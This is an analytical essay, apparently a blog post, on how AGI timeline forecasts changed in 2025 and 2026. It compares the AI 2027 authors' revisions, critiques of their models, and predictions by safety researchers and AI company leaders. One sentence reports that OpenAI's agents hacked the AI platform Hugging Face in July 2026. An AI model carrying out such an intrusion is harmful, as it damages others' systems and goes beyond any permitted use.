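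How much a disappointing year should matter depends on how far ahead one is planning. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), gives forecasts for the full automation of AI research and development. Between the start of 2025 and August, he cut his estimate of the chance of this happening by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but his estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. On these forecasts, a policy that makes sense only if AI research is automated by 2029 became two-fifths less likely to be justified, while one that allows until 2033 became a tenth less likely.

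Dates still matter for some decisions. Greenblatt has written that moving from a 20% to a 50% chance of full automation within three years should change people's strategy considerably. Two commenters on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* also raised objections that are stronger the further off AGI is. Arepo argued that money spent on AI safety might otherwise go to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. David T pointed out that a successful campaign to pause AI could needlessly hold back medicine and economic growth if the systems it stopped would never have become dangerous.

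The argument that the case never depended on a near date is therefore sound for research and preparation, which take years anyway, but weaker for a pause or an emergency law. It is also a little awkward because advocates chose to talk about dates. AI 2027, their most widely read statement in 2025, had a year in its title.

### People who did expect too much of 2025

Some people in the safety community thought the attacks were careless, but also that many of their colleagues had expected too much too soon and should say so. Greenblatt did so about two weeks after GPT-5 launched. Before 2025 he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling, and he had thought that an AI might have a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. He estimated that progress had still been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but much of that could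 have come from a single jump with o3. A participant in *tdko's Shortform* likewise concluded that the "faster exponential" some people had expected did not hold up.

Greenblatt now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, it would have passed 16 hours in late November 2026. By May 2026, METR was already warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so he may have overcorrected.

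Yarrow Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, published in December 2025, made the most emotional appeal for a reckoning. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has put a great deal of money and talent into AI safety. Bouchard thinks AGI is "not even close", rather than taking the middle position. Bouchard wrote the essay for the day the AI investment boom collapses, and asks the movement to examine itself then as it did in 2022, after the fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange's founder had been one of the movement's main donors.

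Bouchard particularly fears two responses to a failed prediction. One is to reinterpret the prediction until it looks correct. The essay's example is Dario Amodei, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. When that time had passed, he said this was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When pressed, he said it was true "on many teams, not uniformly". The other response is to postpone the date by a year each time, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving Teslas.

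Zvi, who had bet against Amodei's prediction, agreed that it was plainly wrong. He thought Amodei had misjudged the technology's capabilities less than how quickly companies would adopt it. He also faulted himself for being too polite about the prediction at the time, which is roughly the kind of accounting Bouchard was asking for.

Bouchard's link between a financial crash and AGI is less convincing. Bouchard says that investors are pricing in only an ordinary improvement in office software and customer service, not AGI, and reasons that if AI can't manage even that, AGI must be a long way off. This would follow if the boom collapsed because the products didn't work. But investors can also lose fortunes by paying too much for technology that works, and a crash of that kind would be weak evidence about how far off AGI is.

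Bouchard also cites a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. One commenter, Mjreard, replied that a person can call something unlikely and still give it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify the movement's work. Another commenter, Jason, said the survey is consistent with experts holding that view but doesn't show that most of them do.

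Mjreard nevertheless agreed that effective altruists "are overestimating the imminence of AGI" and would lose some credibility for it. He wanted people to stress how unsure they were and defend the work anyway, as they had before ChatGPT. Jason suggested asking separately whether the movement spends too much on AI and whether its reasoning about AI has become sloppier since ChatGPT. Someone can admit to the sloppiness without giving up the work, which seems the most honest position for safety advocates who did expect too much of 2025.

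### What the two sides disagree about

With the looser claims on both sides set aside, four disagreements remain.

- Which dates did safety advocates publish, and for what? Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI has force if prominent advocates gave high odds to AGI within a year or two. If they gave it 5% and most of their probability lay in the 2030s, he was arguing with somebody else.
- What did they expect AI to be able to do in 2025? Here a forecaster can be wrong about the year and still right about AGI, or the reverse. Marcus's objection to research agents by late 2025 is a dispute of this kind, as is Greenblatt's disappointment over the eight hours.
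- Did they expect one company to have pulled ahead by then? Zvi granted that the competition was closer than one would have expected, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each plausibly had the best model at some point. However, Obsolete points out that a company whose AI could automate research would have good reason to keep it secret, in which case the public rankings that Sacks relied on might not reveal its lead.
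- Can anything refute a warning that has no date? No product launch can count against Russell's concern if it is compatible with AGI in 2030 and with AGI in 2060, but evidence about control could. If researchers found a reliable way to keep much more capable systems doing what people intend, the warning would lose most of its force whatever the date.

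## What dates the AI 2027 authors gave

Critics cited *AI 2027* more often than any other text. From December 2022 until January 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 for AGI, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. His median was 2028 when he and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. He moved it to the end of 2029 in August, the month GPT-5 was released, and to 2030 by the winter. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the supporting forecast of dates, had a median of 2031 at publication and 2035 by January 2026. The group moved its dates earlier during 2026, and in November its forecasters said that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

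### Median dates for AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, collected both men's past forecasts in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
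| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the recent entries, AGI means what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than many definitions of AGI. Some older entries are for other milestones or are rough reconstructions. The 2018 figure is the group's guess at the median implied by a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 forecast was for when AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023.

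Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI roughly four decades earlier, so he hasn't simply kept postponing one date. Lifland moved his almost three decades earlier between 2021 and April 2025. He had at first assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates, so he discounted their views. In 2022 he noticed that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median ten years earlier. If their more recent forecasts are closer to the truth, both men's largest error was expecting AGI much too late.

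However, Kokotajlo's median slipped by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026 (the group counts "2027" as the middle of that year). An uneventful year alone would have moved it by only months, so he must have changed his mind about how fast AI was advancing.

Some of his reasons were similar to the critics'. In February 2025 he credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between scoring well on tests and being able to do a real job. He added that he probably found it convincing because of events like "the pretraining slowdown". So part of the slowdown argument had persuaded *AI 2027*'s lead author before he published it and six months before GPT-5 was released. His largest shift of the year, about a year and a half, came in August, when he talked with Ryan Greenblatt and then endorsed the general direction of Greenblatt's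 reassessment.

### The two models of April 2025

In the scenario, the superhuman coder sets off the takeoff, so the timeline depends on when it arrives. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined this milestone strictly. Using 5% of its computing power, a company would have to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when this would happen.

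The first model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. It starts from the 15-minute tasks that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time in March 2025, and assumes that this horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that would take a little over 16 doublings, which at a steady pace means about six years, until spring 2031.

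But Lifland gave only a 45% chance to steady doubling. He gave another 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. On that curve, the same 16 doublings take about 37 months, until spring 2028. He gave the remaining 10% to a slowing trend. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research before it can take over that research, which brings all these dates forward. Lifland's median over thousands of runs, with different values for each uncertain quantity, was August 2027. Jurkovic, who thought a horizon of six working weeks might be enough, also got 2027.

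The second model begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI agents with human experts. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then how much longer it would take to close the gaps between passing that test and doing the real job. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to handle longer tasks, 6 for it to work without constant automatic feedback, about 7 for it to become cheap and fast enough, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. With three smaller gaps, his estimates total 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress, but AI's help with research again shortens the wait. His median from this model was December 2028. FutureSearch, a team of professional forecasters who made their own estimates of the gaps, got 2032.

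Lifland believed neither answer. He thought the models might rest on confused reasoning or leave something out, and his other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later ones. So his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year for the step from there to AGI. His figures, which he corrected in May 2025, show how far a median can be from the most likely year.

| Forecast of the superhuman coder | Most likely year | Median | 80% range |
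|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Gaps model, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Gaps model, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
| Lifland's own view, April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |

The May corrections moved the two medians later by 18 and 15 months, mostly because of a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. That is a large shift from one round of feedback a month after publication, but the most likely year for a superhuman coder stayed at or near 2027.

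### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models and their code. The most striking objection was that the accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 10*T*. With *T* at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

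This happens whatever horizon the AI starts with and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland answered that someone who starts from such a short horizon should also think the accelerating curve less likely, since the argument for it is stronger for long tasks. That is a fair reply about nanoseconds, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure.

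titotal also ran the assumed speed-up of research backwards. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress in algorithms only 3–30% faster. In the gaps model, the authors had drawn a curve through past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. And a graph that Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had shared online as the *AI 2027* trend had not come from either model.

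Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and accepted that the gaps model might be better without RE-Bench. They defended using judgement where data was lacking, and called their forecast the best available. They said that even the corrected models gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which they thought was enough to take seriously.

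The AI 2027 authors first said that the criticism wouldn't significantly change their overall median, but later amended this to say that it plausibly would. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

In December 2025 the authors acknowledged another error, in how their code calculated AI's effect on research speed. For example, AI might make research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. The authors had meant the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, so that research would go 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead applied this growth to the total speed, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave 3.06. The error made the median date of the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

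titotal's broader complaint, that the modelling looked more rigorous than it was, largely holds up. Lifland had considered warning readers how much depended on intuition, but hesitated because some might then dismiss the forecast altogether. In December Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a disclaimer saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A reader who had trusted the 2027 date because of the graphs and the code would have wanted to know that in April.

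But the critique did not show that 2027 was wrong. To illustrate how wide a range of forecasts the data allow, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements, without endorsing any of them. Their dates for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never, and most were within ten years. Since curves that fit the past can give such different dates, a forecaster should be less confident of any particular year, including a late one.

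### Whether 2027 was the prediction

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a year in the title of *AI 2027* and encouraged readers to take it seriously. They called the scenario their "best guess", wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and listed their forecasting credentials, including a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on the 2021 scenario could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Because Kokotajlo's record was advertised in this way, it is fair for readers to hold him to the new date.

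AI 2027 opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade", which is much looser than the title. The authors said that they were depicting one of many possible futures, and compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The summary of the supporting forecast also included Lifland's 2030 estimate. These hedges made it clear that the authors were unsure, but the introduction did not say that their medians fell after 2027, which would have prevented the later confusion.

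Kokotajlo told a much larger audience the same thing six weeks later, in a New York Times interview headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The columnist Ross Douthat introduced him by saying that "some kind of machine god" might be with us by 2027. Early in the conversation, Kokotajlo offered a disclaimer that the scenario had been a best guess, that things could go faster or slower, and that he now thought it would "probably be more like 2028 instead of 2027" (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

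About a minute later, while explaining the plot, Kokotajlo said "we predict" that AI systems will get good enough in early 2027 to automate the work of software engineers. He had just given a later date as his own view, so a careful listener could work out that early 2027 was the scenario's date, but others might have taken it as his own prediction.

In November 2025 he wrote that the group's dates "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. The May interview shows that this was true, though some readers took it for an excuse made up after the fact. On 22 November the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". That describes Kokotajlo's median of 2028 well, but it understates the gap for Lifland, whose median for AGI was four years after 2027.

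The authors' most likely year for AGI was 2027, and readers were entitled to take it that way. But the authors did not think AGI was more likely than not by the end of that year. Concluding that they did was an easy mistake, and the authors share the blame for it. The AI Futures Project has conceded that it didn't report its old medians very prominently.

The difference matters a great deal in judging whether the forecast failed. It might not matter much to a politician deciding whether to prepare, since a one-in-four chance of superhuman coders within three years would already be alarming.

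### The headlines of January 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on 31 December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post also reported that the doomsday date had moved.

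They were right that the dates had moved later, but they got the size of the change wrong. The AI Futures Project explained that they had started from 2027, the old modal year, and that most had taken the new date from a single run of the new model with every uncertain quantity set to its median. The result of that run differs from the forecast's mode and slightly from its median. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a median length of six months and a small chance of taking years. The medians add up to twelve months, but the project will probably take longer.

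The stories also presented Lifland's estimates, which the model's website showed first, as Kokotajlo's. The site labeled the estimates as Lifland's, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default. Lifland himself put AGI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because he thought the model made the takeoff too slow.

In October, Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 that January, so the article reported a shift of about two and a half years as one of seven. The article was also out of date, because his forecast had moved earlier since January.

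Gary Marcus wrongly inferred from Kokotajlo's longer dates that Kokotajlo now thought AGI unlikely this decade. In November 2025, Kokotajlo summarized his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". If his median fell in the middle of 2030, and that year held a tenth of his probability, he gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. With the median of December 2030 that he gave in January, the same assumption makes it about 40%. Few people would call something with a 40% chance unlikely, especially if they thought it might kill everyone. If the decade includes 2030, he thought AGI about as likely as not to arrive within it.

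Marcus had better support for his claim that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's median was by then well past that date, so he too thought AGI would probably come later. But Marcus added that it "never was" coming in that period, and Kokotajlo's revision does not support that. Someone who lowers their estimate from even odds to, say, one in three has not conceded that the event was always impossible.

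### The dates come forward in 2026

The group's next forecast, in April 2026, moved the other way, toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Because these dates are for coding rather than AGI, comparing mid-2028 with Kokotajlo's December 2030 date for AGI would overstate the change by a year.

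In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their dates had again become slightly earlier. They no longer relied on time horizons alone, because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the speed multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That points to spring 2028, and the full model gives an earlier date because the growth itself speeds up. Methods based on company revenue and on time horizons gave similar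 answers, as did a comparison with *AI 2027* itself. AI Futures Project now thought real progress was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Those estimates depend heavily on how much faster programmers think they have become. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times, which the authors assumed was too high. That was a sensible precaution, given that programmers in METR's trial believed they were working faster when they were actually slower.

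By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, according to a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post. The reader also noted that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had slipped from 25% to 23%. His median had moved two years earlier since January, even though his most likely year had moved later. The August figures are also newly conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows. Before that, it was unclear even within the group whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing down.

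The latest revision was much bigger. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given progress this fast less than a 4% chance by November.

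In a post whose title ends with "Will Happen in 2027 After All", all the forecasters in the group say they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their estimates of the chance of AGI, which they define as AI that can outdo top experts at nearly everything, by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%. Forecasters at the low end of that range still have a median of 2028 or later.

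Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, thinks people are overreacting to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything, because it may need data that companies can only collect slowly from the outside world. METR's report has no evidence on that step. This is a good objection to the 35–65%, but a much weaker one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

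Kokotajlo has not hedged much since. In late November he debated Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert above 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on.

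### Which criticisms fit these dates

Krishnan and Karpf, who attacked the idea that AGI was imminent, could have quoted a real forecast. For two years, *AI 2027*'s lead author had thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by around 2027, and he had said so publicly. In February 2024 he said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. He then decided that this was too early. When Krishnan wrote in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding", he accurately described how this group's dates had changed over the year.

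Krishnan said in August 2025 that events had "effectively proven wrong" the notion of imminent AGI. Events could not yet have proved a 2027 median wrong, and Kokotajlo had already abandoned his. Karpf's claim that the authors had given us about two years until the machines take over matches the scenario's plot, but not their forecasts. Kokotajlo's median that month was more than four years away, and Lifland's date, 2033, was later still. Bender and Hanna's charge that the scenario treats AGI by 2027 as inevitable is the least accurate of these, because Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought in April 2025 that AGI would probably take longer.

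Critics could make a better argument from the size of the revisions. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 in nine months. Ten months later, he and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Large revisions are reasonable after surprising evidence, and METR's report surprised many other people too. But a forecast that can move by years within a few months is a poor basis for any policy that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year. This was equally true in January 2026, when newspapers were reporting the delay as good news.

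The AI 2027 authors have now committed to 2027 more firmly than they did in the scenario. In April 2025, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and Lifland thought even a superhuman coder would probably come later. In November 2026, they all put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 above one half. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and no deliberate slowdown explains why, the forecast will be a clearer failure than any the critics could cite in 2025.

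## What dates other safety advocates and AI company leaders gave

Safety advocates outside the *AI 2027* group predicted human-level AI at dates from 2027 to the 2040s, most of which are still ahead. The failed forecasts for 2025 came mostly from people who run AI companies and from enthusiasts on social media. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and also warns about the dangers of AI, made one of them.

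### Advocates with later dates

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could match or beat people at most cognitive tasks within "a few years to a couple of decades". Before ChatGPT, he had thought it would take between a few decades and a century. He was most worried that it would happen within five years, because governments and scientists would probably need longer to prepare. He said Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, now gave the same range. LeCun is well known for dismissing the idea that AI could wipe people out, so not everyone who gave an early date expected a catastrophe.

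A month later, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away "with 90% confidence". That range began in August 2028, so he expected 2025 to pass without human-level AI. If he split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it about a 5% chance of arriving before the range began.

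Hinton gave the same range with less confidence, telling The Asia Business Daily around the end of 2023 that AI had a 50% chance of surpassing human intelligence in the next 5 to 20 years. In April 2025 his range was 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less, according to PPC Land. That August, days after GPT-5 came out, the Las Vegas Review-Journal quoted him calling 5 to 20 years a "reasonable bet". These ranges begin in late 2028, 2029 and 2030, so the window has moved later about as fast as time has passed. Critics could fairly complain that someone who always says 5 to 20 years can never be wrong, but with a window 15 years wide, he may simply have been repeating a round number.

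Stuart Russell named no year. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he put the chance that the AI bubble will burst at 75% and called the evidence for AI's usefulness "pretty mixed, even for routine software production". That is close to the critics' view. He hoped a crash would bring a decade of respite to redirect the technology, but he still expected AGI eventually.

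People who forecast AI in more detail mostly chose the early 2030s. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a median estimate of 2036 for transformative AI, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*. In October 2025 she told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that she expected AI better than the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Soon afterwards she gave this a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. She said she wrote this down because some people act as if "so-called 'doomers'" must expect superintelligence to kill everyone "in the next five minutes". Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that transformative AI was plausible within 5 years and more likely than not within 10.

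### Advocates with early dates

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a much bolder forecast. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that also grades old forecasts, quotes him as giving a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He meant AI that can replace people more cheaply in most jobs, with jobs that carry more power counting for more. If AGI has not arrived by then, someone who had trusted Critch and a forecaster who said 15% equally should favour the second forecaster by more than 3 to 1.

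Max Tegmark said in August 2025, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". He gave no probability and said only that we "could" lose control, but people who heard him will reasonably expect something alarming by August 2027. Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, thought humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. David Krueger, an AI professor who campaigns on the risk of extinction, expected "the real AI" in about five years and extinction probably within a few years of that.

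Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made the weakest of the advocates' forecasts for 2025. He asked when AI would be able to cause a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and said the answer "seems to be this year". Taylor grades this as probably false. The absence of a disaster doesn't refute him, because he was forecasting a capability, but she found no strong sign of the capability either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which suggests his worry was premature but had some basis.

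The safety researcher known as davidad guessed that by this month, December 2026, the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms would "probably be closed". He was probably somewhat too early, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, even after moving their dates sharply earlier in November.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
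|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Transformative AI | 30% by 2033 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| Yoshua Bengio | August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, 90% confidence | Bengio |
| Geoffrey Hinton | End of 2023 | AI surpassing human intelligence | 50% within 5 to 20 years | The Asia Business Daily |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that does an AI researcher's work | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | His essay |
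| Andrew Critch | 2025 | AI that replaces people in most jobs, weighted by power | 75% by end of 2028 | Taylor |
| Miles Brundage | 2025 | AI "clearly superhuman in most respects" | "Very roughly" by end of 2027 | Taylor |
| David Krueger | 2025 | "The real AI" | About 5 years | Taylor |
| Steven Byrnes, safety researcher | 2025 | The next paradigm in AI | "Probably 5 to 25 years" | Taylor |
| Max Tegmark | August 2025 | Something "we could lose control over" | Two years | Press interview |
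| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 5 to 20 years, a "reasonable bet" | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | September 2025 | AGI, by a typical definition | Median 2031, loosely held | Zvi |
| Ajeya Cotra | October 2025 | AI better than top experts at any remote computer task | Early 2030s | Wiblin |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Autumn 2025 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | About 6% by early 2027 | Redwood Research |

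Nobody in the table expected AGI in 2025, but Critch, Brundage and Tegmark all pointed to 2027 or 2028, as *AI 2027* did. A critic in 2025 would have been right to say that some prominent advocates thought AGI was two or three years off, but calling this the movement's view would have left out its most famous members.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and its scorecard

Karpf wrote that Leopold Aschenbrenner had insisted AGI would arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner's claim in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was slightly weaker. He wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

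Aschenbrenner extrapolated from two trends. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year, and that better algorithms were worth another threefold. Together, these would multiply effective computing power by ten each year and by 10,000 over four years. He likened the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to a preschooler growing into a bright high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

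A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after the essay, covered eight of his predictions. It listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

The three predictions on track were that AI would outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective computing power would keep growing at roughly his rate, and that investment would rise sharply. Investment had exceeded his projections. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall far behind as American companies kept their algorithms secret. Those models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. A commenter agreed that the prediction had missed but objected that it was not clearly wrong, since investors plainly still thought the closed models had an advantage. AGI by 2027 was among the predictions still undecided, because AI coded well but nobody had shown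 it doing research from start to finish without help.

According to the scorecard, revenue was also well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. That judgement was soon out of date. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reports that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together were on track to pass $200 billion by December.

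Karpf therefore attacked a forecast that Aschenbrenner had actually made, with a date and a milestone. He did so more than two years before it was due, and the evidence since then has mostly favoured Aschenbrenner.

### What company leaders forecast

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor grades this prediction mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". Less than a month remains for that prediction to come true.

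Sam Altman was vaguer. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term. Accounts differ on whether he ever promised it for 2025. Goldman recalls him suggesting in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, while Zvi says Altman never claimed that it would arrive that year or that GPT-5 would be AGI. Both can be right if Altman raised the possibility without committing himself, which would still help explain why people were so disappointed by GPT-5.

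In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). His prediction was more accurate than it seemed for most of 2025. By December, Wiblin says, tens of thousands of programmers were reporting that they could hand whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. However, METR measures how long its tasks take newcomers. An engineer who knows a company's software well may do some of those tasks in a tenth of the time, so doing well on them isn't the same as doing an engineer's job.

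In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve. That September, Zvi estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that goes into finished products. A commenter on Zvi's post thought the prediction was too vague to call wrong, because Amodei hadn't said whether he meant Anthropic or the whole economy. Amodei later defended it as true within Anthropic. But according to Wiblin, Anthropic said in mid-2026, after both deadlines, that Claude was writing 80% of its code. Unless the company had changed how it counts, the prediction was wrong even for Anthropic.

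The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, even though it was probably already writing most of the code they kept. People still have to decide what they want written and check the result.

AI companies sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. But in May 2026, one of its models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

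| Who | When | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 ("probably") | Mostly false | Taylor |
| Mark Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI mid-level engineer in 2025 ("probably") | Arguable | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | False | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Redwood Research |
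| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Powerful AI "plausible" by 2030 | Open | Fortune |
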